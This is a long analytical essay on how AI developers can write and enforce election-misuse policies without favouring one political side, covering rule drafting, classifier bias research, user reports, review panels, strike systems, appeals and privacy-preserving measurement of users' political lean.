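Listing permitted uses protects people from overcautious reviewers. Bluesky (2026) welcomes criticism, partisan opinion, satire and debate about the voting process in its midterm rules, and commits to treating every party and candidate alike. OpenAI lists examples of permitted campaign work. Anthropic's policy exempts disclosed parody, satire and fiction from a rule on impersonation, and makes exceptions for security research and journalism in other sections, but its elections section has none. In practice, Anthropic does accept campaign material. When it tested its models with 600 election prompts in April, the 300 legitimate ones included requests for campaign content that its 2024 policy would have prohibited.

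The last test is to estimate how the rule would affect each side before adopting it. The developer can apply a draft to past conversations without sanctioning anyone, then count the violations and lawful uses it would have caught. The sample must be very large when violations are rare. At the 0.002% rate Anthropic found in October, a developer would have to examine about 20 million conversations to find 400 violations.

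The estimate also depends on who uses the product. Axios reported that the Democratic National Committee had barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but let them use Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. A Google restriction on campaign work might have affected the committee's staff, but the same restriction from OpenAI or Anthropic would have had little effect on them.

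The ratio between the two sides doesn't show how many honest campaigns a rule affects. Suppose 300 campaigns on side A and 100 on side B automate their messages, and 10% of those on each side hide that a machine wrote them. A ban on all automated messaging would affect 400 campaigns, 360 of which deceived nobody. A ban on hiding the automation would affect only the 40 that did. The ratio is three to one under either rule, but the narrower rule affects no honest campaigns. If a developer has a duty to look for less lopsided rules, it should count the honest users affected as well as the gap between the sides.

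### Three rules compared

The table applies three short rules to five invented requests, assuming that each user plans to publish the result as genuine.

| Request | "No political misinformation" | "No false statements about how, when or where to vote" | "No networks of fake personas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaflet with the wrong polling date | Violation | Violation | Allowed |
| A signed article that exaggerates the cost of a rival's tax plan | Depends on the reviewer | Allowed | Allowed |
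| A post predicting that officials will rig the count | Depends on the reviewer | Allowed | Allowed |
| A fabricated recording of a candidate taking a bribe | Violation | Allowed | Allowed |
| Forty accurate comments about electricity bills under forty invented names | Probably allowed | Allowed | Violation |

"No political misinformation" is the broadest rule, but it requires reviewers to assess predictions, statistics and motives. Drafters from opposing parties would probably disagree about the tax article, so the rule would do badly when they swapped the parties. In the United States, it would probably affect conservatives more, if AI users resemble the people in the social media studies. The developer could then justify many of its bans only by defending a political judgement. Cautious users would also avoid legitimate work, such as a one-sided but honest leaflet or a teacher's quiz about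 false claims. The rule would probably still allow the forty comments, which would deceive readers about how many people were complaining.

The rule on voting information does better on most of the tests. The harm is specific and often irreversible, because someone who misses an election cannot vote in it later. Supporters of any party can compare a leaflet with the official instructions. If a developer banned 90 accounts on one side and 30 on the other for giving wrong polling dates, it could justify each ban without relying on anyone's politics. It might still have overlooked violators on the side with fewer bans.

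The main drawback of a ban on false voting instructions is that it would also catch people who make honest mistakes. A court may move a deadline a few days before an election, leaving a campaigner with outdated leaflets, or the model may supply the wrong date itself. Official instructions may also be unreliable where one party controls the election authority. A better draft might read: "Do not knowingly prepare instructions for voters that misstate the current law on how, when or where to vote. Satire, fiction, teaching, research and reporting remain allowed." It is hard to tell what a user knows, but a developer could send a correction first and sanction only users who continued. Even this rule would not cover someone who persuaded people to stay at home by claiming that the count was rigged.

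A rule against networks of fake personas concerns who is speaking, so reviewers can enforce it without deciding whether the message is true. For example, OpenAI could ban the China-linked accounts that posed as ordinary Americans without deciding whether data centres raise electricity bills. But the rule doesn't cover a lone fake persona, a liar who uses a real name, or a paid influencer who conceals the sponsor. Anthropic covers concealed sponsorship in a separate clause.

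Taken literally, the rule would also cover a novelist's characters, or the invented voters that Republican strategists use to predict reactions to events, so it should apply only to personas meant to make the public believe that separate people are speaking. The developer would have to infer that intention from evidence such as a posting schedule, or instructions to vary the style so that the comments look unrelated. Known networks of such personas come from many countries and promote many causes, so it would be hard to predict which party's supporters would lose more accounts.

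### The choice of harms

Even a rule about conduct reflects a decision about which harms matter, so it can affect one political side more than the other. Anthropic's combined section on deception removes one such imbalance by applying the same prohibition to fake reviews and fake testimonials, but others remain. A rule against fake personas would stop a poor campaign from inventing forty people, but not a rich one from paying forty real people to post scripted comments. OpenAI's limit on scale similarly favours a campaign with enough volunteers to write by hand what a smaller one would have to automate.

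No wording will remove this problem entirely, but a developer can publish a draft with its reasons and ask people on both sides which comparable harms it has left out. If side A's supporters point to undisclosed payments, the developer should either cover them or give a reason for the omission that it would also give to side B. Anthropic's clause on hidden sponsorship shows how a policy can cover the rich campaign's method too, at least when the campaign conceals that it is paying.

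Even if the choice of harms is imperfect, people can comply with rules about conduct without giving up their opinions. Someone who thinks electricity bills are too high can still say so once, under a real name. Under a rule against political misinformation, that person might have to drop the complaint if a reviewer considered it misleading.

### What narrow rules let through

Both narrow rules would allow the fabricated recording in the table, even though it could do more damage than a misprinted leaflet. A developer can add another narrow rule, because passing off a fabricated recording of a real person as genuine is also a specific act. Anthropic's elections section covers fabricated statements and undisclosed synthetic media that falsely appear to come from a candidate. Several such rules can prohibit much of what a broad one would, but the developer may discover the gaps only after somebody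 has exploited them.

Some influence involves no false statement or false identity. The bots that OPB describes could learn what worries each voter and adapt their arguments to it, while being open about what they are. For such harms, changing the product may work better than prohibiting content. *There is No Universal Election Integrity Playbook for Platforms* (Corbeil and Ferentinos, 2026) argues that election teams should examine how a product moves information and establishes credibility before asking what to prohibit. It points out that the same misleading claim behaves differently in a video feed and a private messaging service.

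Their argument concerns social media, but AI developers can change their products too, for example by limiting bulk output or requiring automated messages to identify themselves. In October, OpenAI said that ChatGPT now produces cartoon-style pictures when asked for images that depict election interference or might discourage voting. This makes people less likely to mistake an invented scene for evidence, while still allowing social commentary. Such limits could affect one side more, but getting a cartoon instead of a realistic picture is a much smaller loss for a user than being banned.

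It is also uncertain how much damage a stricter rule would prevent. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) noted that the two operations OpenAI shut down did not appear to have been effective, though their methods were plainly deceptive. A stricter rule, such as OpenAI's ban on automated outreach, is easier to justify for private messages sent to voters in bulk than for public posts, because opponents and fact-checkers cannot answer claims they never see.

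## Detection, review, penalties and appeals

Even a carefully worded rule can fall more heavily on one political side, because bias can enter when the developer looks for violations, judges ambiguous cases, chooses penalties or hears appeals. A bias at any of these stages needs its own remedy, because rewording the rule won't correct it.

### What classifiers miss and what they wrongly flag

*Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, describes an early political test of an AI developer's classifier that is now mainly of historical interest. Rozado combined 356 unflattering adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 sentences about each of many social groups, then ran them through OpenAI's moderation system. In January 2023 the system was more likely to label an insult as hateful when it was about Democrats or liberals than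 when the same insult was about Republicans or conservatives. The effect was modest, with party labels accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores and ideological labels for about 7%.

Rozado varied the target of the insult, not the politics of its author. People who insult conservatives are presumably mostly their opponents, so missing more of those insults would have lowered the detection rate on the left without falsely accusing any conservatives. The right response is to catch the violations the system misses.

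In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven AI systems for detecting hate speech, including OpenAI's and Mistral's dedicated moderation services and general models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They built more than 1.3 million sentences by inserting the names of 125 groups into the same hateful, neutral and positive phrases. For the same hateful sentences about "woke people", the average hate-speech score ranged from 0.417 on OpenAI's service to 0.943 on Mistral's. Rewording the instructions to the general models made little difference to their answers, so the disagreement seems to come from the models themselves.

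OpenAI's service appeared to flag anything that scored above about 0.40, and Mistral's anything above 0.629, whichever group the sentence concerned. Fasching and Lelkes point out that a uniform cut-off can hide a bias in the scores. If a classifier gives an insult 0.45 when it mentions one party and 0.35 when it mentions the other, a cut-off of 0.40 flags only the first, and a developer that audited only the cut-off would miss the bias.

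Some systems also react more to the name of a group than to what the sentence says about it. Mistral's service gave positive sentences about white nationalists scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's scores averaged 0.02. Neither approach is clearly right, since praise for white nationalists may be propaganda or a line of dialogue in a novel. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, found that they often misclassified counter-speech as hate. Someone who asks a model for help answering a slur may have to quote it, and could be flagged along with the person who wrote it.

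Innocent users face a different risk, which is that moderation models flag their harmless comments. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a paired test on 5,000 harmless comments. The test put a short introduction before each comment, such as a statement that it came from a discussion about politics, and changed only the topic words. The table shows the percentage-point rise in false positives compared with a neutral introduction.

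| Model | Introduction mentioning Democrats | Introduction mentioning Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.38 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 1.06 |

These models are several generations old. Even effects this small matter when nearly everyone is innocent, because an extra 0.16 percentage points means 1,600 more false flags per million harmless comments. The earlier example of two equal-sized sides had only about 500 wrongful sanctions per million accounts. Human reviewers would have to clear most of the extra flags to prevent a gap.

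A model's instructions can also bias its judgements. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) gave models short descriptions of characters to play, had them answer a 62-question political quiz in character, and kept the characters with the most extreme results. The models then judged 688 Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled as hateful towards a political group. The table shows the share of posts each model flagged when playing left-wing and right-wing characters.

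| Target of the post | Llama 3.1 8B (left / right) | Qwen2.5 32B (left / right) | Llama 3.1 70B (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 54.8% / 41.5% | 49.8% / 44.4% | 64.9% / 49.0% |
| Liberals | 66.4% / 47.9% | 54.0% / 37.3% | 69.6% / 51.0% |
| Republicans | 51.2% / 40.6% | 45.1% / 51.4% | 55.5% / 68.0% |
| Conservatives | 56.2% / 42.0% | 43.4% / 50.9% | 53.9% / 61.6% |

The smallest model flagged more of everything when it played a left-wing character. The two larger models favored their character's side. An average can hide this bias. Across posts about Democrats and Republicans combined, the largest model flagged 60% in left-wing roles and 59% in right-wing ones. On a separate set of 10,000 general statements, its accuracy was 78% with or without a character.

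The experiment tested what a model can do when told to act as a partisan, an instruction no sensible developer would give its classifier, so it doesn't show how a model behaves by default. An earlier study by three of the same researchers, *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), found no correlation between a persona's politics and a model's decisions about hateful memes. Safety training may also help. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) found that models with more safety training were harder to sway with political personas, and more accurate (69.0% against 64.1%), than "uncensored" ones. But every model they tested had trouble with irony and was overconfident, so a developer can't rely on a model's stated certainty to decide which flags need a human reviewer.

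Nearly all of this research concerns hate speech and toxicity, which overlap only partly with rules against election deception. A classifier could treat both sides' insults equally and still mistake one side's ordinary campaign slogans for a coordinated operation. The developer therefore needs to test the classifier on each rule separately before choosing a cut-off score. Each test should use both lawful requests and violations, and compare the scores when the parties are swapped. The developer should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

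### Reports, tips and the choice of investigations

Developers also learn of misuse from people, and people tend to notice their opponents' offences more readily than their allies'. In *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025), Enock, Margetts and Bright ran five experiments in which Americans read invented social media comments and flagged any they would normally report. In the one on party politics, 316 Democrats and Republicans saw 24 abusive comments and 24 mildly critical ones, aimed at either their own party or the other. The other experiments covered vaccination, climate change and abortion. Participants flagged about half of the abuse overall, but they were 17% to 63% more likely to flag it when it targeted their own side.

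Reporting biases roughly cancel only if the two sides have equally many active reporters and equally strong biases. Suppose each side posts the same amount of abuse about the other, and everyone is 40% more likely to report abuse aimed at their own side. If three-quarters of the people who file reports support side B, side A's abuse will attract about 18% more reports than side B's. A mass-reporting campaign by side B's supporters would widen the difference.

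The usual defence against mass reporting is to treat a report as a reason to look, not as evidence of a violation. A hundred reports about one shared conversation should then put it in the review queue once. This removes the effect of the number of reports, but it can't reveal violations that nobody reported. User reports also matter less to an AI developer than to a social network, because other people rarely see a private conversation.

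Tips to investigators raise a similar problem, with higher stakes. A campaign with a well-funded research team can send a developer a detailed dossier on its opponent's fake accounts, while a poorer campaign sends nothing. If each side runs 100 deceptive accounts, and investigators pursue 60% of the leads on side A and 20% of those on side B, they will ban three times as many accounts on side A, even though every ban on both sides is correct.

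The imbalance may also reinforce itself. Anthropic uses its investigators' findings to improve its classifiers. This is sensible, but it could make the classifiers best at recognising the kinds of operations the investigators already knew about. New leads would then involve similar operations.

A developer can counter this by recording every lead and why it did or did not pursue it. It can also reserve part of its investigators' time for accounts drawn at random from those with suspicious features unrelated to political content, such as a payment card shared with dozens of other accounts, or hundreds of short texts produced on a fixed schedule. Violations are so rare that drawing from all accounts would waste most of that time. The suspicious features could still be more common on one side, for example if its campaigns share accounts among volunteers, so investigators should record how often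 each feature leads to a confirmed violation.

### Human review

Unsupervised review can be politically biased, as research on Reddit's volunteer moderators shows. *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* (Godfrey, 2024) is an interview with Justin Huang of the University of Michigan about research on more than a hundred local Reddit communities. Moderators were more likely to remove comments that opposed their own politics. Reddit leans left on average, but Huang stressed that the bias is not limited to one side. The moderators own their communities and answer to almost nobody, whereas a developer's reviewers work under instructions and can be checked. Huang recommends similar controls for volunteers: clear reasons for removal, notices to the people affected, and monitoring of each moderator's decisions.

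Written criteria are the easiest safeguard to adopt. For a rule against networks of fake personas, reviewers could record on a form whether the user requested several named speakers and meant to publish the text as genuine, and which passages support each answer. A reviewer who has to quote a passage will find it harder to act on a general dislike of the user's cause. Partisans may also agree more than they expect to. Solomon and colleagues (2024), cited in *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), found that partisans agree on which hate speech to censor without knowing it. Criteria help less when the evidence is ambiguous, as with a list of characters that could be for a novel or a fake campaign.

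A further step is to hide political markers from reviewers. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes evidence that both people and models judge the same words differently once they know the source. In a 2018 study by Hanel and colleagues, Democrats and Republicans agreed more with harmless aphorisms when the researchers credited them to politicians from their own party. A 2025 study by Germani and Spitale found a comparable effect in four AI systems. In one example, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% with no author named to 0% when the researchers attributed it to "a person from China". This study varied nationality rather than party, but a party label could plausibly have the same effect.

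Before a case reaches a reviewer, software could replace the names of parties and candidates with placeholders and remove the user's name and employer. Reviewers of a fake-persona case mostly need the number of personas, the posting schedule and the instructions to vary the style, which redaction would leave intact. Redaction may make satire impossible to judge, because the joke can depend on the politician's identity, and a reviewer can't check voting instructions without knowing the place. The subject will often reveal the political side anyway. As a compromise, reviewers could record a decision on the redacted version, then open the full text and explain any change to that decision. The explanations would show how often political details changed the result, and in whose favour.

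### Politically mixed panels

An experiment on note-writing gives some support to mixed panels, provided their members don't know one another's party. For *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) recruited 432 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2023. Each participant wrote a note giving context for one of 40 political posts, then revised it with a partner over chat. Some pairs shared a party and others didn't, and the researchers told only some pairs each other's party. A panel of experts and 1,610 other Democrats and Republicans then rated the notes' helpfulness from 0 to 10.

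The experts rated jointly written notes higher than notes written alone. Knowing the partner's party reduced that benefit, according to ratings by the experts and both parties' supporters. Some pairs who knew wrote joint notes that were slightly worse than their separate ones. For Republicans' posts, mixed pairs improved notes more than all-Republican pairs did, but all-Democratic pairs did about as well as all-Republican ones. The mix of parties made no difference for notes on Democrats' posts.

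The case for anonymity is stronger than the case for mixing. Everyone also wrote alone first, so some of the improvement could come from having a second try. Writing a helpful note is different from deciding whether to close an account, where the developer cares most about consistency.

A more basic advantage of mixed panels is that they can cancel opposite biases. Suppose each reviewer confirms a borderline draft as a violation 60% of the time if its author is an opponent and 40% of the time if the author is an ally. If 80% of reviewers support side B and each works alone, they will confirm 56% of side A's borderline drafts and 44% of side B's, a ratio of 1.27. If the developer instead assigns one reviewer from each side and requires both to agree, each side's drafts have a 24% chance of confirmation. The ratio falls to one, but the developer also lets through many more borderline drafts.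 This method works only if the two biases are equally strong and reviewers are willing to say which side they support. Asking employees about their politics is intrusive, so a developer might prefer outside reviewers who volunteer that information.

### When reviewers cannot agree

Requiring one reviewer from each side to agree is a small version of bridging, the method X uses to select Community Notes. Its record there shows that the most divisive cases can go without a verdict. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings. Of the notes that called a post misleading, 12% reached helpful status, 3% were judged unhelpful, and 85% never got a verdict.

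Notes about elections did worse than others in all four countries they compared, from a month before each vote until a week after it.

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation reached helpful status, presumably because neither side is inclined to defend scammers. Some of the failed election notes may have deserved to fail. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) checked this in *The trust-consensus paradox*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. They judged 11 of the 25 proposed notes on the 2024 US elections with the most votes to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards. X had published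 two. The sample is small and the assessments are the analysts' own, but the results suggest that disagreement blocked sound notes as well as bad ones.

Bridging is also slow. Half of the notes that X displayed in early 2025 appeared more than 15 hours after the post, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. De la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 widely seen false or harmful posts about two hurricanes in 2024 and found that only 10% had a visible note, which took a median of 46 hours to appear. By then most people who would ever see the posts had seen them. False voting instructions posted on the eve of an election would do their damage before notes this slow appeared.

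Someone with a large following can also mobilise the crowd of raters. One influencer asked more than 100,000 followers to vote down a note on a claim that a hurricane had been manufactured. A surge of "unhelpful" ratings followed within the hour, and the note then disappeared.

An AI developer couldn't copy the system, because it can't show private conversations to a million volunteers. But it could apply the principle in advance. Months before an election, a panel from both sides could work through a few hundred invented or anonymised examples, and the developer could adopt the ones both sides agree on as precedents. Reviewers would then apply the precedents within hours. Where the panel remains split, the developer learns, before anyone has lost an account, that its rule is unclear or contested.

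Urgent cases without a precedent need a default for when reviewers disagree. If the default is always no sanction, supporters of either party can protect their allies by refusing to agree, and if it is always a ban, they can remove their opponents the same way. A temporary measure limits the damage from both tactics. For example, the developer could hold a bulk messaging job for a day while two reviewers examine it, without restricting the rest of the account.

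### How strikes magnify differences

Many enforcement systems count violations, often called strikes, and close an account after a set number. This forgives occasional lapses, but it also turns a moderate difference in conduct into a large difference in bans.

Suppose each user's violations occur at random and independently, with an average of *m* a year, and that the developer catches all of them. The number of violations then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent random events. The chance that a user commits three or more in a year is:

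1 − e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m + m²/2)

For side B, with an average of 0.5 violations a year, the chance is 1.4%. For side A, with an average of 1, it is 8.0%. Side A's users break the rule twice as often and lose their accounts 5.6 times as often. The same calculation for other limits gives:

| Violations needed for a ban | Side A banned in a year | Side B banned in a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 39.3% | 1.6 |
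| 2 | 26.4% | 9.0% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 8.0% | 1.4% | 5.6 |
| 5 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 21 |

A higher strike limit raises the ratio but spares nearly everyone on both sides. Moving from one strike to three cuts side A's bans by almost seven-eighths. A developer that cared only about lowering the ratio would ban people for a first offence, which would be worse for users on both sides.

The same magnification applies to biased detection. If users on both sides average one violation a year but the developer catches all of side A's violations and half of side B's, it again bans 8.0% of side A's users and 1.4% of side B's.

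A three-strike rule magnifies the gap in false alarms even more, because false alarms are rare. If an innocent user on side A averages 0.04 false strikes a year and one on side B averages 0.02, about 10 innocent users per million on side A will reach three strikes, against 1.3 per million on side B. That is nearly eight times as many, or roughly two cubed. The danger to innocent users is greater than these numbers suggest, because a classifier's mistakes are not independent. If it misreads a slogan once, it will probably misread it every time the same person uses it. A reviewer learns little more from three flags for one slogan than from one, so the developer should count them as a single strike and check the classifier.

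The 5.6 figure also depends on everyone on a side having the same violation rate. If instead 5% of side A's users and 2.5% of side B's commit 20 violations a year and everyone else commits none, the averages are still 1 and 0.5, but nearly all the offenders on both sides will reach three strikes and the ratio will be about two. A developer can check which case is closer to reality by looking at how violations are spread among its users.

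### Alternatives to a fixed number of strikes

Making strikes expire helps people whose lapses are far apart. If the count returns to zero every three months, the chance of a ban within a year falls to about 0.9% for side A and 0.1% for side B. But the ratio between the two sides' chances rises to 7.3, so expiry is a poor way to narrow the gap. It is justified because two careless requests in January are weak evidence about a request in December.

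Scaling penalties to severity changes what ban totals measure. In a simple strike system, three exaggerated leaflets can get someone banned, while a forged recording of a candidate counts as one strike. If the developer reserves bans for serious violations and answers minor ones with a warning or a refusal, the gap in bans between the two sides will reflect the gap in serious misconduct. For example, if side A commits twice as many minor violations as side B but the same number of serious ones, both sides will receive the same number of bans.

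Deciding which violations are serious can favour one side as much as the choice of rules can. The developer should rank types of violation by how many people each could deceive and whether the harm is reversible, and it should do this before it looks at who commits them. Otherwise it might rank a violation as more serious because one party commits it more often.

Restricting a feature is often better than closing an account. A user who mass-produces campaign messages could lose bulk output for a month, and one who makes deceptive images of candidates could lose image generation, while both keep the model for work and study. A wrongly sanctioned user also loses less. Feature limits do little against professional operators, who treat accounts as disposable. Losing one feature on one account would hardly have hindered the Bangladeshi operator who rotated through 29 Claude accounts, so providers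 should remove every connected account in such a network at once.

### Prominent users

Developers have reason to hesitate before banning a candidate or a large customer, because a mistaken ban could disrupt a campaign and attract accusations of interference. But an exemption for prominent people rarely treats parties equally. A party in government has more ministers and officials, so it would have more exempt users. If the exemption covers 300 politicians on side A and 100 on side B, side A gains more protection even though the same rule applies to both.

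Community Notes has no such exemption, but its results differ by status. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 9.7% of posts with proposed notes ended up with a helpful one when X had verified the account as being of public interest before its 2022 policy change, compared with 14.0% for unverified accounts. Famous people may post fewer plain falsehoods, or delete more of the posts that get notes. Their loyal supporters can also block agreement on notes, which would in effect give them an unintended exemption.

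It is more defensible to review prominent users' cases with extra care while holding them to the same rules as everyone else. Before closing a candidate's account, the developer could require a second reviewer and a decision within a day. It could offer this to every registered candidate for an office, including challengers, and record each time the second reviewer overruled the first. Sales staff shouldn't take part. Otherwise, a large customer with an account manager could get warnings and private explanations where an ordinary subscriber would get a ban, and political campaigns differ greatly in how much they spend.

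### Notices

People can contest a decision only if they know what it was about. A useful notice states which policy clause was broken, what the user did and when, and what the penalty is and how long it will last. It also tells the user whether a person or only an automated system made the decision, how to appeal, and when to expect an answer. For example, a notice might say, "On 3 March this account was used to produce forty comments on a local election under forty invented names, with instructions to make them look unrelated. This breaks our rule against fake personas. A reviewer confirmed the decision." A user who wanted the comments for a novel could explain that in an appeal, but would have nothing specific to answer if the notice cited only a violation of the usage policy.

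Having to write a specific notice also makes the developer check its decision. If the reviewer can't describe the conduct without mentioning the user's opinions, the rule or the decision probably needs review. The notice also gives the banned user's supporters something to argue about besides the developer's motive.

Developers have a reason to leave detection methods out of an enforcement notice, because a professional operator who learns which payment card or writing habit exposed the network will avoid it next time. The notice can still describe what the user did. If the decision rests entirely on undisclosed signals, the user can't challenge them, so the person hearing the appeal needs to see them.

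### Who hears appeals, and what reversals mean

The person who hears an appeal should not have made the original decision, and should reach a view before reading the first reviewer's reasons. Running the same classifier again would mostly repeat any mistake it made. For rules about political content, two people from different political sides could hear the appeal without knowing each other's party. Government relations staff should stay out of individual cases, since they have the strongest reason to consider how the result will look.

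The timing of an appeal can matter as much as its result. A campaign that loses its account six days before an election gains nothing from a reversal two weeks later. The developer could hear such appeals within a day, whichever party files them, or restore harmless functions such as translation while the appeal is pending.

A low number of reversals may mean that the appeal process is weak, although companies sometimes cite it as evidence that their bans are accurate.

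| | Accurate bans, careful appeals | Inaccurate bans, weak appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful bans | 100 | 2,000 |
| Appeals from wrongly banned users | 12 | 120 |
| Wrongful bans reversed | 12 | 12 |
| Reversals per 100 appeals | 3 | 3 |
| Wrongful bans left in place | 88 | 1,988 |

The published figures would be the same in both cases, and close to Anthropic's results for most of 2025. The developer can tell the cases apart by having fresh reviewers examine a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed. A sample of 500 would contain about 5 wrongful bans in one case and about 100 in the other.

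A rise in reversals is equally ambiguous, as Anthropic's figures for early 2026 showed. A developer that treats every reversal as an embarrassment will discourage its staff from admitting mistakes.

Appeals can create a political gap even when the original bans were equally accurate on both sides. Suppose each side has 1,000 banned accounts, 100 of them banned by mistake, and reviewers correct every mistake that is appealed. On side B, 60 of the wrongly banned users appeal, but on side A only 20 do, perhaps because they expect the company to ignore them. Side A is left with 980 bans and side B with 940, and side A has twice as many wrongful bans, 80 against 40. People could then mistake side A's lower number of reversals for proof that its bans were more accurate.

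When one appeal reveals that a classifier misread a slogan, the developer can reopen every other ban that relied on the same flag, so that correction doesn't depend on who complains. Users who had given up on the company would get their accounts back without having to ask.

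## Measuring political lean without keeping files on users

To find out whether it bans one political side more often, a developer needs some measure of its users' politics. But keeping a list of each user's politics would be dangerous. Hackers could steal it, a government could demand it, and employees could use it to treat one side's customers worse. People might also stop discussing politics with a model if they knew its developer was recording their opinions. The developer needs only totals for each side, because a political gap is a difference between groups. It can estimate those totals without storing a political label for any user, though every method has errors that could hide a real gap or produce a false one.

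### How researchers inferred party on Twitter

People on social networks tend to follow accounts that share their views. In *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, Mosleh and Rand scored each Democratic public figure or organisation −1 and each Republican one +1, then averaged the scores of the accounts each user followed. Someone who followed three Republicans and one Democrat would get 0.5. These averages correlated at 0.86 with the results of an older method that also looked at whom people followed. In *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025) instead estimated ideology from more than 3.5 billion retweets.

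Even on Twitter, many people gave too few clues to their political lean. About 122.6 million users followed at least one of the 950 accounts on Mosleh and Rand's list, but only 38.3 million, or 31%, followed at least three, as the researchers required. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* left out users who followed no political accounts. Researchers also have to choose the cutoff for each side. On the older method's scale from −2.5 to 2.5, Mosleh and Rand counted anyone above 0 as conservative, while Renault and colleagues counted only people above 1 as Republican.

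AI developers have no follows or retweets from which to infer a user's political lean, and few conversations reveal a preference. Anthropic found that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations, and such a question may not show which way an undecided voter leans.

### Five ways to measure lean

| Method | What it measures | Main source of error | What someone has to hold |
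|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling content | The side a text favours | People who write for a side they don't support | A temporary label on each conversation |
| Inferring user lean | The side a user probably supports | Guesses from weak clues | A political profile of each account |
| Voluntary survey | The side people say they support | Unequal response rates and false answers | The answers of those who took part |
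| Area voting data | How a user's neighbours voted | Users who differ from their neighbours | Each user's approximate location |
| Outside party | Whatever its own source measures, such as a survey | That source's errors, plus failed matches | Users' politics, held outside the developer |

Labelling content is the least intrusive method, because the developer can count the labels and then delete them. It is also the right way to check whether a classifier treats pro-A and pro-B leaflets alike. Because a classifier responds to the text, the developer doesn't need to know how the writers vote. Content labels are much less reliable for comparing the conduct of two parties' supporters, since foreign operators and hired agencies also write partisan text.

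The labelling model needs a label for texts that favour neither side. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will answer a question about every conversation, even when the conversation contains no relevant evidence. If asked to infer users' attitudes to running, it might label someone who wanted book recommendations as disliking exercise. If asked to infer everyone's politics, it could just as easily assign a political side to someone who asked about farming or public transport.

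Inferring each user's lean increases that risk and creates the file that the developer should avoid. The model might guess from a person's job, dialect or home town, which would record stereotypes as data. Its errors could also overlap with the enforcement classifier's. If the same slogan triggers both, an innocent side B supporter who quotes it will be counted as a wrongly flagged supporter of side A. A wrong guess can be as dangerous to the user as a correct one if a hostile government obtains it.

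A developer could measure political lean by surveying its users. Anthropic has interviewed 81,000 Claude users, and in April 2026 it launched a separate survey on the economic effects of AI (Anthropic, 2026). Asking banned users about their politics would be harder, partly because one side's supporters may be more likely to answer. Suppose a developer bans 1,000 supporters of each side, and 20% of those on side A answer its survey but only 10% of those on side B. The responses will wrongly suggest that it banned twice as many supporters of side A. Comparing them with a survey of users who were never sanctioned corrects this error if side A's supporters are also twice as likely to answer that survey. The correction fails if being banned reduces one side's response rate more than the other's. Professional operators may also lie or ignore the survey.

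A developer can compare sanction rates with voting data by area without collecting political information about individuals. Anthropic has published Claude use by US state since September 2025. But states contain many supporters of both parties, which makes the results ambiguous. Suppose side A wins 60% of the vote in one state and 40% in another, and the developer sanctions 0.22% of users in the first and 0.18% in the second. If each side's rate is the same in both states, and users vote like their neighbours, those figures imply a rate of 0.3% for side A and 0.1% for side B. But the same figures would appear if both sides were sanctioned at the same rate within each state, 0.22% in the first and 0.18% in the second.

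Smaller areas would separate the parties better but would also make individuals easier to identify. Political use is already sparse at state level. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found enough political conversations to report in only eight of the eleven states that held primaries in May 2026.

To limit what the developer knows, an outside party such as a university could survey users about their politics, identified only by random codes, and ask the developer which codes belong to sanctioned accounts. The university would publish totals and delete its records. This would keep users' answers from the developer and their names and conversations from the university. Someone who obtained both organisations' records could still combine them, so the arrangement depends on prompt deletion and on the university's ability to resist demands for the data.

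The nearest precedent is a 2026 pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each set their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic, its contracts allowed it to review their work only for accuracy, user privacy, confidential company information and material that could help people break its rules. The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company, but they received only summaries and totals, and nothing that linked the data to users. Anthropic decided which results to release, and withheld or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study. In a study of political bias, the outside party should be able to report how many of the withheld results concerned each side.

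### Analysing conversations in aggregate

The pilot used a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced and that Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. It turns a large sample of conversations into descriptions of groups:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details.
2. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones into clusters.
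3. The system discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations.
4. Claude writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. A further check by a model removes any summary that still contains private information.
6. The system arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones.

Multiple-choice questions are simpler, because the system only has to tally the answers. A developer could ask which side a conversation favours, if any, and whether it breaks an election rule, then publish the combined totals.

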